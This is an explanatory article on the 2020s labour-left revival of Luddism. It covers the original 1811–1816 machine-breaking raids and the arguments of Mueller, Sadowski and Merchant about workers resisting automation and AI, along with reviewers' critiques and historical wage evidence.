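# The labour-left revival of Luddism against automation and AI in the 2020s

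## Who the Luddites were and who took up their name in the 2020s

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in organised raids between 1811 and 1816. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to an unconfirmed story, smashed two knitting frames in 1779. Since the middle of the twentieth century, "Luddite" has mostly been an insult for people who dislike new technology or cannot work it. In the 2020s a group of left-wing writers, among them Gavin Mueller, Jathan Sadowski and Brian Merchant, reclaimed the name for workers who resist machines that employers use against them. They base this revival on the claim that the original Luddites objected only to what their employers were doing with machinery, not to machinery itself, which is truer of some Luddites than of others.

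### The raids

The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in *The machine breakers* (1952) that Luddism covered several kinds of machine-breaking, which mostly went on independently of each other. These kinds differed by region and trade, but officials at the time treated them as one thing.

The first raids took place at Arnold, Nottinghamshire, in March 1811, and raids became frequent that November. The raiders were framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on the stocking frame, a hand-powered knitting machine. Most of them rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who ran the trade. Neither the frame nor the practice of breaking it was new. The preamble to the *Protection of Stocking Frames* Act of 1788 describes knitters destroying "great Numbers" of frames when discontent arose. The knitters wanted better rates of pay, and they wanted hosiers to stop using wide frames to make cheap,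 inferior goods. In their letters they appealed to the standing of the Company of Framework Knitters, a recognised trade body that already negotiated openly with the masters.

In the West Riding of Yorkshire, from early 1812, the raiders were croppers, highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface. They attacked two finishing machines, the gig mill and the shearing frame. Here the workers objected to the machines themselves, which threatened the whole trade with unemployment. Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and four men led by George Mellor ambushed and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

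Cotton weavers in Lancashire targeted steam-powered looms, which were lowering their wages. A large crowd attacked Burton's Mill in Middleton, and the defenders fired on it, killing several people. Luddites set fire to a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton. Unlike the knitters, the weavers had no long-standing trade body, and their letters were more likely to ask for government reforms, such as higher minimum wages and an end to child labour.

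Popular retellings tend to mix up the three regions. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026), a feature on the word's history, puts automated power looms in Nottingham, where the trade was knitting. The power looms that Luddites broke were in Lancashire. NPR also states that there were no unions at the time, but some existed, though they were illegal and weak. Hobsbawm quotes the town clerk of Nottingham reporting in 1814 that a "combination" of framework knitters was on strike against the firm of J. and George Ray.

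### What Parliament did

The government sent 12,000 troops, which Hobsbawm points out was a larger force than the army Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. Most of them were militia or part-time cavalry. Parliament also changed the law. In the widely reprinted essay *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, Sadowski (2021) writes that the factory owners persuaded the state to make frame-breaking "a treasonous crime punishable by hanging". The punishment is correct, but the crime was a felony rather than treason, which was a separate crime against the Crown. Under the Frame Breaking Act of 20 March 1812, an offender was "guilty of Felony" and would suffer death "without Benefit of Clergy", which meant without an old legal plea that could soften the sentence.

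The Act was also narrower than most accounts suggest. It covered frames and goods in the hosiery and lace trades, and machinery in mills that prepared or spun yarn for them. It did not cover the croppers' shearing frames or the weavers' power looms. Frame-breaking had already been a felony since 1788, punishable by seven to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and the 1812 Act raised the penalty to death. In a protest of 2 March, recorded in Hansard, some peers complained that the bill attached this penalty to wording copied from an earlier act that was never written with the death penalty in mind. Lord Byron had already opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords.

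In December 1813 Parliament replaced the death penalty with transportation, for life or for at least seven years. It restored the death penalty in July 1817, by which time the movement was largely over. Judges do not seem to have passed any death sentences under the 1812 Act. They used older capital laws instead. At York in January 1813 the authorities charged more than sixty men, many of whom had no connection with the movement, and thirty went free. Three men hanged for Horsfall's murder, and fourteen more hanged on one day. The fourteen left fifty-seven children, according to an 1890 newspaper account that Pittwater Online News reprinted beside Sadowski's essay.

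### How carefully the Luddites chose their targets

Much of the revival's account of Luddite history depends on the claim that Luddites chose their targets by how the owners behaved. Sadowski makes a strong version of this claim, writing that they attacked manufacturers known for low wages, unsafe work or a forced pace, and that even within a single factory they broke some owners' machines and spared others. He cites the historians David Noble and Adrian Randall for the essay's next points but gives no source for this one.

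For the Midlands the claim is fairly well founded. Hobsbawm found that Luddites there attacked machines "whether new or old" to force concessions on wages and other matters, and that the great East Midlands movement of 1811–12 was not directed against new machinery at all. The system of hiring frames also makes selective breaking plausible, since frames standing side by side could belong to different hosiers. ("Factory" is the wrong word for most of these places, though; knitters worked at home or in small workshops.)

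On 30 January 1812, *The Times* reported from Nottinghamshire that at least sixty frames had been broken over two nights and that Ludd had threatened to destroy "all frames without exception" (quoted by the word-history site Wordorigins in *Luddite*, 2025). The newspaper had no sympathy for the raiders, and people who bargain by threat have reason to exaggerate, but the report is still hard to reconcile with the picture of the Luddites as unfailingly precise.

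In Yorkshire and Lancashire, croppers and weavers also chose which machines to break, but they chose by type, because they wanted that type gone. Hobsbawm's clearest example of selective machine-breaking dates from 1778–80, a generation before the Luddites. Lancashire rioters spared spinning jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. They too chose by the machine, not its owner's record. Hobsbawm would answer that workers everywhere had the same aim, to defend their jobs and their customary standard of life, including their freedom and dignity, and that whether a machine threatened these depended on circumstances. That seems right about their motives, but it does not show that a cropper would have spared a shearing frame because its owner paid well. The claim that the Luddites chose by the owner's conduct is therefore reasonable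 for Nottinghamshire but doubtful for Yorkshire and Lancashire, and Sadowski offers no evidence for the part about safety.

### How the name became an insult, and who first defended it

Merchant told NPR that prosecutors began the smear at once by portraying the Luddites as misguided vandals. The bad reputation may well be that old, but "Luddite" became a general insult much later. According to *Luddite*, the word was rare for more than a century and referred only to the events of the 1810s. The earliest broader use it quotes is from February 1947, when a *Houston Chronicle* columnist disclaimed "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy". Google's count of words in books, a rough measure, shows use of the word rising about 300-fold between 1960 and 2000, as computers spread and people came to use it for any unease about them.

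In everyday use, "Luddite" now describes two failings: incompetence with technology, such as being unable to send an emoji, and blanket refusal to use it. Fortune (2023) gives examples of both. Even Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were jointly nominated for a "Luddite Award" in December 2015 after they warned about artificial intelligence.

Two Marxist historians began the defence of Luddism long before the 2020s. Hobsbawm wrote against colleagues who still treated it as a pointless frenzy. He called it "collective bargaining by riot", which has become the standard phrase. Textile workers were scattered across villages and cottages, had no strike funds, and could easily lose their places to strike-breakers, so an ordinary strike was hard to hold together. Breaking a machine guaranteed a stoppage, because nobody else could work it either, and the shared risk helped to bind the workers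 to each other. The tactic sometimes succeeded, as when Northumberland coalminers burned pit-head machinery in the riots of the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. Hobsbawm did not argue that the Luddites could have stopped mechanisation, and he granted that there was "a good deal of truth" in the view that its triumph was inevitable.

E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) went beyond Hobsbawm's account of Luddism as a bargaining technique. It described the Luddites as people defending older rights and customs that Parliament was dismantling, and moving towards an underground politics. Its long chapter on them, "An Army of Redressers", also covers political conspiracy and the laws against trade unions. The preface to a French edition of the chapter, *Une armée de justiciers*, credits the Luddites with fighting for workers' autonomy and for pride in work well done.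 The writers of the 2020s draw on both historians, but are closer to Thompson when they present Luddism as a considered politics of work.

### The neo-Luddites of the 1990s

The American writer Chellis Glendinning claimed the name before these writers did, publishing "Notes Towards a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in the *Utne Reader* in 1990. In *Specters of Ludd*, a review of Mueller's book, Zachary Loeb lists the manifesto's three principles: neo-Luddites are not anti-technology, all technologies are political, and a purely personal view of technology is dangerously limited. Any of the later writers could endorse these principles, but not necessarily the programme that followed. Glendinning called for dismantling several classes of "destructive" technology, including genetic engineering and computers, and for a new "life-enhancing worldview" in Western societies.

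Kirkpatrick Sale, whose *Rebels Against the Future* linked the Luddites to modern activism, applied the name even more broadly. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Luddites Were Right*, he counts victims of pesticide poisoning, radiation, deforestation and dam-building among modern Luddites. In 1996 a Second Luddite Congress met in Barnesville, Ohio, and declared passive resistance to consumerism and the technologies of the computer age. Loeb, who is sympathetic, judges that the neo-Luddites left behind about half a shelf of books and no real movement.

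Loeb sees this question of dismantling as the main conflict between Glendinning and Mueller. It stems from different starting points. Glendinning and Sale started from what technology does to life on Earth, and asked which kinds a healthy society could keep. The Luddites of the 2020s start from the workplace, and ask who controls a machine and what it does to the people who work with it. They may therefore object to a particular piece of scheduling software without objecting to computers in general.

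### The podcast, the essay and the books

The revival's regular outlet is the podcast *This Machine Kills*, which started in the summer of 2020, when lockdowns had made people more dependent on online platforms. Kevin Crane, reviewing Sadowski's later book for the British socialist site Counterfire, remembers the podcast as part of a belated wave of left-wing analysis of the technology industry, after a decade dominated by business boosters. Its episodes cover the firms and their investors, the workers who make the products and the people who have to live with them. The hosts often attack venture capitalists' reputation as bold and gifted risk-takers.

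The podcast's hosts are the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. and Sadowski, a social scientist at Monash University in Australia. Crane describes Sadowski as a Marxist and Ongweso as an anarchist. On the left, that difference is usually about the state, which anarchists distrust no matter who controls it. Sadowski's 2021 proposals relied heavily on the state. He wanted public institutions to manage data as a collective good, and antitrust law to break up the largest technology companies.

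Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* came out in 2021. Loeb calls it more a manifesto than a history, and its stated aim is "to make Marxists into Luddites" and to turn technology's critics into Marxists. Sadowski's essay followed within months and quotes it as a new book. Reprints give different dates for the essay's first appearance on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Pittwater Online News gives 9 July 2021, but in an issue for the week of 15 August. The Monash reprint is dated 18 August, a blogger linked to the original on 19 August, and Workplace Insight republished it on 27 August. August is much more likely than July, and "July 9" may be a slip for August 9.

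Merchant, an American technology journalist, brought the argument to its largest audience in 2023 with *Blood in the Machine*, a narrative history of the original rebellion. That September, Merchant's *Washington Post* column *Why we should all be Luddites* (2023) ended with the advice that readers should be Luddites too, almost in the words of Sadowski's title. Merchant gave as a modern example the Hollywood actors' and writers' strikes then under way, in which AI was one of the issues. Sadowski's *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025) condenses several years of the podcast into short essays. Its title combines the mechanic's understanding of how a system works with the Luddite's knowledge of whom it serves and when to take it apart.

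### The word in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the reclaimed meaning had spread well beyond the left. NPR made "Luddite" its Word of the Week in June and quoted Merchant's definition: "The real Luddites are anti-technology being used to exploit people." In July the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, published an interview titled *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). The Brookings Institution, another establishment think tank, has published an article titled "We should all be Luddites". The blog A Working Library quotes it with approval. *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* declared a "Hot Luddite Summer".

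"Luddite" is still used as an insult. David Friedberg, an investor and White House adviser, prompted NPR's story by dismissing the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". People who are not allies of the industry also use the word this way. In November Jennifer Thomas (2026), in *The Ghost of Ned Ludd Would Like a Word*, criticised the economist Paul Krugman for writing "we're not Luddites" in a piece about why Americans dislike AI.

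Many people who now proudly call themselves Luddites also use the word in their own sense. Members of the campus Luddite clubs that NPR describes are giving up smartphones, largely because they worry about social media and mental health, and the anonymous organisers of New York's "Summer of Ludd" hold events free of social media. The Nation ties the clubs more closely to fears about AI and work. But students who give up their phones are making a choice about their private lives, and have no employer to bargain with.

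## The argument that workers should resist some machines

Gavin Mueller makes the revival's fullest theoretical case in *Breaking Things at Work*, and gives a shorter version in *Decelerate Now* (2020), an essay for the magazine Logic. Mueller argues that employers choose machines partly to control workers, so socialists cannot simply take those machines over and put them to better use. In Mueller's account, workers who resist the machines together begin to act as a class. Because that takes time, Mueller thinks the left should try to slow technological change, and calls this position decelerationism.

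### Machines as a means of control

Mueller relies on a remark in Marx's *Capital* that one could write a whole history of the inventions since 1830 whose only purpose was to give capital "weapons against working-class revolt". In an interview with the magazine Notes from Below, he gave the assembly line as an example. Workers who walk from station to station have time to talk, smoke and slack off. An assembly line keeps each worker in one spot, repeating one task, so a manager who installs one also ends those conversations. Mueller thinks gig-work apps do something similar, because each courier deals with the software alone.

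Factory owners once knew little about how their workers made things, which let the workers set the pace. The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management" broke each job into small, timed tasks. Managers then understood the work and could replace a skilled worker with a cheaper one, a process known as deskilling.

Some readers, including Milo Mirzai in a review of *Breaking Things at Work*, take Mueller to mean that employers automate for control and not for efficiency. That claim is stronger than the argument needs and harder to believe. An assembly line that stops people talking also produces more cars, and one can't tell from its purchase which of the two the manager wanted. Mueller also applies Marx's remark to the gig mills and stocking frames that the Luddites broke, though it concerns only some inventions, all of them later than the Luddites. Elsewhere in *Capital*, Marx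 was glad that workers had learned to attack the society that used the machines instead of the machines themselves.

One of Mueller's twentieth-century cases is a series of bitter strikes by American coalminers in 1949–50 against continuous mining machines. According to Simon Pirani's review of the book, the Marxist writer Raya Dunayevskaya thought the miners were asking what kind of work people should do, and why thinking and doing should be so far apart, rather than asking for higher wages. This is a theorist's interpretation of what the miners wanted, and Pirani notes that only some of her political circle shared it. Charles Denby, a Detroit car worker in the same circle, asked socialists who expected workers' control to solve the problem whether being "in control" of an automated machine would make the work any lighter or less boring. His question is valid whether or not Dunayevskaya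 was right about the miners, and it leads directly to Mueller's disagreement with other socialists.

### The dispute with left accelerationism

Left accelerationists believe that socialists can take over capitalist technology and use it to free people from work. Aaron Bastani gave the idea its best-known slogan with his book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). According to a review in Radical Philosophy, *Fully automated luxury barbarism*, Bastani argued that current technological trends could eliminate poverty if societies combined them with new economic and social arrangements, including Universal Basic Services. Gareth Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence*, found that Bastani's overriding concern was climate breakdown, despite the flippant-sounding slogan.

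Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams hold a more careful version of this view. In their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), they argued that the left should repurpose existing infrastructure rather than smash it, calling it a "springboard" to a society beyond capitalism. They denied being techno-utopians and wrote that technology was necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action".

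Srnicek and Williams explained their demand for full automation in *Reinventing the Future* (2015), a reply to critics on the blog The Disorder of Things. They argued that employers leave much work unautomated because badly paid workers in poor countries, prisoners and unpaid carers do it more cheaply than machines would. Full automation therefore requires those people to gain enough power to make their labour more expensive. They also wanted the demand to make people ask how employers were introducing automation and whom it was harming. They warned that a world without work could be racist, misogynist or ecologically ruinous, and expected some mixture of these if nobody changed course.

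Mueller replies that firms such as Amazon and Walmart have built their systems around cheap, closely watched labour, so a new owner would inherit the surveillance. His main historical evidence is the Soviet Union. Lenin hoped that Taylor's methods would shorten the working day under socialism. The historian Erik Baker recounts in *Emergency Breaks*, a review of Mueller's book for the magazine Real Life, that the methods instead helped managers to suppress resistance and eliminate what remained of economic democracy. This is decent evidence that a change of owner does not by itself change the labour process, the way work is organised, paced and supervised. It is weaker evidence about the methods themselves, because a dictatorship industrialising quickly would probably have disciplined its workers by whatever means it had.

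In *Fully Decelerated Carbon-Neutral Luddism*, the political scientist James Muldoon (2021) complains that Mueller caricatures earlier Marxists as people who thought machines had no politics. Karl Kautsky, one of Mueller's main targets, wanted "a wide measure of self-government" for workers and warned that a communist economy without workplace democracy could become a basis for despotism. Rosa Luxemburg wanted to reorganise factories around the health and enthusiasm of their workers. Muldoon also points out that Srnicek and Williams call technology "political but flexible" and, like Mueller, oppose Taylorism because its purpose was exploitation. They think most technologies are more ambiguous. A system that centralises decisions, for example, helps a private owner but also gives the public a single place to make decisions collectively.

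Muldoon wrote this for a roundtable on the book held by its publisher, Verso. When Verso announced the roundtable, it promised responses and an extract but did not mention a reply from Mueller, who does not appear to have published one.

On this evidence, the two camps are closer than Mueller makes them sound. Both want people to work less, and both think workers must first become stronger. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, Mueller said he differs from the "post-work utopians" over how to get shorter hours, which he thinks will come through labour politics and not through new technologies. Srnicek and Williams, who think full automation depends on workers' power, could accept most of that. Their remaining disagreement is about how many machines are like Taylorism, and neither side gives an estimate.

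### Resistance and class composition

Mueller argues that scattered workers become a class by acting together, a process usually called class composition, rather than by sharing an income bracket or type of occupation. He values fights over machines largely because they make people act together. The Luddites, for example, had to develop codes, write letters and petition the government, and they relied on whole communities to keep quiet when the authorities questioned them.

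Mueller's modern examples are smaller. Some people who work from home buy a "mouse jiggler", a device that moves the computer mouse so that monitoring software records them as busy. A user may discover that a colleague in the same meeting has one too, and Mueller told Computer Weekly that "that's where things start to happen". He has felt most solidarity in jobs where everyone was breaking the rules together. But people with mouse jigglers may also never find each other, and the theory doesn't establish which outcome is more common.

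Baker asks what the theory offers to people who never encounter industrial technology. Someone working several fast-food jobs, selling contraband on the street or living on disability insurance may have no machine worth breaking. Baker argues that, by 2021, an American working class seemed to be re-forming most visibly in fights over health insurance, housing and policing, all outside the workplace. Brian Martin (2021), in another review of *Breaking Things at Work*, similarly writes that the movement against nuclear power has been very successful without involving many of the industry's workers or relying on sabotage.

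Baker does not think the left has to choose. People who depend less on a wage can take more risks at work, and Baker cites the fast-food workers who refused poverty wages while the United States was paying expanded unemployment benefits. Mueller doesn't mention this criticism in his later interviews, though he does apply Luddism well beyond the factory. In *Lessons from the Luddites*, a radio interview with On the Media, he included farmers who installed pirated software to repair their own tractors, and shoppers who gave themselves discounts at self-checkout tills because the shop was making them do a cashier's job. These examples cover some of the people Baker has in mind, but they do little for a tenant facing eviction over rent.

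### Slowing down

Decelerationism follows from the claim about class. Mueller argues that if employers keep reorganising work, workers scarcely have time to recover, let alone fight. Decelerationism is meant to give them time to organise, and he borrows the critic Walter Benjamin's image of an emergency brake to describe it. He distinguishes it from the "slow lifestyle" popular with better-off people.

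He thinks the idea is already popular. He cites a Pew poll in which 85 per cent of Americans favoured restricting automation to the most dangerous work, and concludes that people are "practically unanimous" in wanting to decelerate. The poll doesn't show that, because people can support a limit on automation without wanting to undermine technological progress generally, let alone join a fight to do it. His policy examples, taken from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, are more modest: Jeremy Corbyn's proposed robot tax in Britain, a cut in South Korea's tax incentives for robotics, and a French law against free shipping on discounted books, which protects bookshops from Amazon.

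Mueller then lists five features of Luddism. It values autonomy, including workers' freedom to set standards and improve their conditions. It treats technology as a site of struggle. It rejects production for its own sake, so greater efficiency is never enough to justify a change. It can spread through collective action, unlike a private moral stance. Finally, it opposes capitalism, which he thinks only struggle can end, not state reforms, an abundance of goods or better planning. The robot tax is hard to reconcile with this last feature. Mueller calls such reforms "an important component" of deceleration, so he presumably sees them as a way to gain time.

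Loeb, whose review is otherwise warm, doubts that workers can always delay a technology. In Mueller's own cases, workers resist most strongly when a machine is new, while they still have the older skills and the public is not yet used to the benefits. Once everyone relies on a technology, as they now do on computers, it is hard to imagine turning it off. Mueller seems to have no direct answer to this, although slower change would at least prolong the period when a machine is new. The objection also fits computers better than it fits the Luddites, because the Nottinghamshire knitters showed that workers can resist an old machine when it is put to a new use.

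### Sadowski's programme and his two figures

Jathan Sadowski's 2021 essay is less about how workers become a class than about who governs technology. Sadowski holds that no technology is sacred and that each is worthwhile only to the extent that it benefits society. He therefore demands democratic control, which his proposals on public data and antitrust law are meant to put into practice.

This programme is for citizens as much as for workers, and the two groups may want different things. Customers who like next-day delivery greatly outnumber the people who pack the parcels. Muldoon explains that Kautsky worried about the opposite case, in which workers with full control of a powerful industry might raise their own wages and prices without considering everyone else. His solution was to balance producers' interests against the community's. Mueller and Sadowski each start from one of these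 sets of interests, and neither explains how to balance the two.

Sadowski's *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025) encourages readers to ask of any machine how it works, as a mechanic would, and whom it serves, as a Luddite would. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism* (2025), he described the Luddite's decision more exactly, saying that a machine doesn't deserve to exist if it is doing irreparable harm and there is no feasible way to modify it.

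That is the closest any of these writers comes to a rule, and it leaves plenty of room for repair. The University of California Press summary of the book describes taking machines apart "to be rebuilt for new purposes or destroyed for good", and Srnicek and Williams would readily accept the rebuilding.

Paula Lacey, reviewing the book for the British socialist magazine Red Pepper, found the diagnosis so strong that the ending disappointed her. Sadowski opens the final chapter by admitting that it offers no solutions. He calls for people to intervene against capital but makes "only vague allusions to 'smashing'", and Lacey fears that an individual, abstract politics of refusal will not be forceful enough. The criticism is fair to the book but less fair to Sadowski's work as a whole, since his 2021 essay had proposed institutions and laws. He was also more specific with Hendrix, suggesting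 that employees refuse a new tool before it becomes standard and explain to the boss why it makes the work worse. An employee who does this alone is still vulnerable, which is close to Lacey's worry about individual refusal.

### A warehouse scanner

Suppose a warehouse gives each worker a handheld scanner. The scanner directs the worker to a shelf, records the item they pick up, and times the gap between scans. Software compares the worker's pace with a target and reports anyone who falls behind.

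Mueller's concern for autonomy counts against this scanner, because it takes away the worker's control over the route and the pace. He also rejects production for its own sake, so the company can't defend the scanner just by showing that workers now pick more items per hour. The case is harder if the faster pace allows a four-day week at the same pay. Mueller wants people to work less, but his features don't determine how much autonomy they should give up to do so.

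His other features concern the conflict with management rather than the scanner itself. If technology is a site of struggle, workers may bargain over the device, but that doesn't settle whether they should ask for its removal, a lower target or more money. Collective action favours refusing together over one worker secretly fooling the timer. Antagonism gives workers a reason to distrust a friendlier scanner designed by management, but it doesn't help a workers' co-operative decide whether to buy one.

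Sadowski's mechanic gets further by distinguishing the scanner's two functions, tracking stock and timing workers. To track stock, the company needs to know which item left which shelf, but not how many seconds a particular person took. The Luddite then asks whom each function serves. Stock records help the company and its customers, while the timing mainly helps the managers who enforce the target. Since someone could switch the timing off, under Sadowski's rule workers should modify the scanner and keep it. The rule doesn't settle what to do when workers disagree, for instance if the quicker ones earn a bonus and like being timed. It also doesn't specify whether the pickers, the customers or a regulator should judge the harm.

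Muldoon's most serious objection is that Mueller gives no way to tell harmful uses of technology from beneficial ones, though Muldoon accepts that bosses often bring in new systems to squeeze more work out of people. Mueller came closest to an answer when On the Media asked him how to determine whether a technology is good. He cited Harry Braverman, a factory worker turned socialist writer, who proposed building workers' own experience, values and needs into the design of technology. In practice this means asking the people who do the job, which is sensible and would probably identify the scanner's timer as harmful. But outsiders could not use it as a test, and Mueller may not want a test they could use, since he thinks a movement needs "no preconstructed plan".

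Workers sometimes manage without a test. The interviewer for Notes from Below told Mueller about cleaners at a British university whose employer wanted them to clock in and out with a thumb scanner. Through their union, IWGB, the cleaners said they would never use it, and they made the employer remove it. Mueller was delighted, because people often insist that opposing progress never works. But the cleaners were resisting the device before it had become routine, as Loeb would expect. It is harder for warehouse workers to resist a scanner that was already in use when they started.

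### Hammers, strikes and the law

Mueller is less keen on literal machine-breaking than his title suggests. Pirani quotes him saying in the book that he is not telling movements to "go out and break machines", only showing that workers have repeatedly done so. Mueller follows Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, an activist in the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), who in 1916 defined sabotage as the deliberate "withdrawal of efficiency", which covers absenteeism, go-slows and strikes as well as damage. He tells people with qualms about damage that it is one possible tactic among many. He doesn't expect unions to endorse it, and notes that even the IWW disowned its own pamphlets on sabotage. But he doesn't rule it out. HOLO's *What Tech Workers Can Learn from Luddite Histories* (2023) quotes him writing in the New York Times that year that breaking with the future planned by Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk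 could take more than legislation and "might require a few hammers".

Sadowski has moved further away from machine-breaking. In 2021 he wrote that a new Luddism would not "necessarily (or only)" attack smart fridges, data servers and warehouses. By 2025 he told Hendrix that smashing a technology can no longer solve the problems it causes, because they are political and affect everyone. He described the wrecking and burning of a Waymo driverless car by a crowd in the San Francisco area as a cathartic outburst.

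Sadowski's preferred example was Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. The commission made companies delete data they had obtained illegally and the algorithms they had built from it, which Sadowski counts as the literal destruction of a technology. In an older case from Mueller's book, Loeb notes, Congress supported workers who had gone on strike against Taylor's methods at the Watertown Arsenal.

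The critics hold a range of views on breaking machines. Baker counts walkouts, mass resignations and sick-ins as sabotage even when nobody damages any equipment. Loeb leaves open whether people need to break some technologies. Lacey, who wanted more than allusions from Sadowski, suggests that the data centres Sadowski describes would "ignite the imagination of a militant Luddite". Srnicek and Williams, who judged tactics by whether they work, rejected smashing infrastructure and thought even marches and occupations could become comforting substitutes for success.

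## Merchant's history and the evidence on machines, wages and resistance

Mueller and Sadowski argue mainly from theory and use the Luddites as examples. Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) tells the Luddites' story at length, in short chapters that each follow one person. The main character is George Mellor, the Yorkshire cropper who led the ambush on William Horsfall. Other chapters follow the mill owner William Cartwright, Lord Byron and the Prince Regent. The reviewer George Yatchisin found the chapters on Robert Blincoe the most powerful. Blincoe was an orphan who started work in a cotton mill at seven and endured a decade of forced labour.

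Merchant describes the 1810s in the language of the 2020s. He calls factory owners "tech titans" who are "disrupting" textiles, as Mueller noted in a New York Times review that Business Standard (2023) reprinted as *The Luddites of Big Tech*. The last part of the book covers Amazon warehouses, Uber drivers and the threat AI poses to office and creative work.

Merchant's central claim is that owners choose to automate. He draws this lesson from the Luddites: "robots aren't taking our jobs. Our bosses are." He thinks calling automation inevitable distracts attention from the person who decided to buy the machine. In *A Real and Un-Automated Horse*, published in the Cleveland Review of Books, Patrick McGinty quotes a broader version of the claim, in which Merchant blames two centuries of conflict on a "profoundly undemocratic" way of bringing technology into society.

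The broader version is easier to defend. According to the historian Jennifer Delton, in *What Now, Humanist?*, many factory owners in Merchant's book wanted to honour their customary obligations to their workers, but if they didn't buy the machines, they lost the market to competitors who did. These owners had little choice. Parliament had more, because it could have set rules for the whole trade.

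### What the reviewers accepted and disputed

Reviewers mostly accepted the history. Dave Karpf, who writes about the politics of technology, called the story "uncontroversial among academic specialists" and thought Merchant's contribution was to use it to challenge the usual story of progress. Delton called it "superb history". Robert Bellafiore, writing from the right in *Learning From the Luddites* (Washington Free Beacon), also welcomed the correction but found the storytelling breathless.

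Merchant's portrait of Mellor deserves more doubt than it received. In a passage that McGinty quotes, Merchant has Mellor blame the owners and not their machinery. Few Luddites left a record of their opinions, since an admission could get them hanged, and Merchant sometimes imagines what Mellor was thinking. Mellor was also a cropper, and croppers had the strongest reason of any Luddites to want a machine gone. *Justice, death or revenge* (Samantha Floreani, 2023) recounts an argument from the book in which John Booth, rather than Mellor, separates the machine from its owner. Booth suggests that machinery could be a blessing if society were "differently constituted". Mellor answers "If! If! If!" and asks what use such sermons are to starving men.

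The modern parallels divided reviewers more. Karpf admired the comparison between weavers and Amazon warehouse workers. McGinty saw the Luddites' successors in the San Francisco protesters who disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Delton thought the examples showed how weak resistance had become, and asked what good it did to recommend unions when American unions were weaker than at any time since 1935. She also asked whether the technology itself might be the problem, as some of AI's inventors fear. If it is, a union or a democratic collective might control it no better than a company does.

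Each modern parallel fits some Luddites better than others. Uber's app changed how a company paid and supervised drivers without replacing them, which resembles the Nottinghamshire dispute over frames that the knitters already used. A driverless taxi is closer to the croppers' shearing frame, because it removes the job. Both comparisons understate how much the law has changed. Chris Smalls, who led a successful union drive at an Amazon warehouse and is Merchant's nearest modern equivalent to Mellor, could organise openly, which was illegal in Mellor's time.

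### What happened to the handloom weavers

The revival's case also depends on machines having made workers worse off. Cotton handloom weavers are the best-documented case, and machines at first made them richer. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, explain that the cheap yarn had to be woven and that weaving machines were not yet in general use. Thousands of people, many of them former spinners, took up the handloom. In the trade's golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reputedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

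The MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson take their later figures mainly from wage series that the statistician George Wood published in 1910. Pay is in old pence (d), twelve to the shilling.

| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers' weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Factory workers' weekly pay | 121d | 124d |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

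The weavers' real pay more than halved in fourteen years, and by 1820 it was about a quarter of its golden-age peak. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The witnesses were asking for government help and may have exaggerated, but observers with no sympathy for the weavers also described their poverty.

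According to Merchant, a Lancashire weaver's weekly pay fell from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 shillings in 1811. Power looms can't explain most of that fall, because Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813, against more than 200,000 handloom weavers, and the early models were hardly faster than a person. The most likely cause is that weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so too many people took it up during the golden age. Power looms are a much better explanation for why pay kept falling, to 75d (just over 6 shillings) by 1830, and never recovered, since their number grew to 14,150 by 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. These figures cover only the weavers, and the other two Luddite trades, the knitters and croppers, had different grievances.

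By 1820 factories paid more than handloom weaving, yet the number of handloom weavers had kept rising. Some historians attribute this to stubborn independence. Acemoglu and Johnson think that was part of the reason, but that the mills also weren't hiring fast enough to take in so many people. The weavers' independence also had a value that wage figures don't measure. E. P. Thompson described families who worked around the loom together, ate when they chose, and could talk or sing as they worked. A weaver who went into the mill gave that up.

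### Engels' pause

While weavers lost income, British workers in general gained very little for several decades. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of industrial Manchester in the 1840s. In an earlier paper, *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, Allen calculated that output per worker rose 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated. The profit rate doubled, and profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of labour and land. In *Engels' Pause*, Allen found that real wages began to grow in line with productivity after the middle of the century.

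Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, accepted that wages bought little more than before but disputed that employers had taken the difference. He found that labour's share of national income changed little. Both findings can be true because workers spent their wages largely on food, while a mill owner compared wages with the price of cloth. If bread gets dearer and cloth gets cheaper, a week's wages can be worth more cloth every year and still buy the worker no more bread. Crafts concluded that economists looking for a case in which labour-saving technology badly reduced labour's share "must look elsewhere".

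Crafts's finding weakens the revival's account of who gained and suggests that machines were not the main reason for stagnant wages. Other historians have proposed different causes. Joel Mokyr, for example, points to bad harvests, the effect of the Napoleonic Wars on grain prices, and unprecedented population growth.

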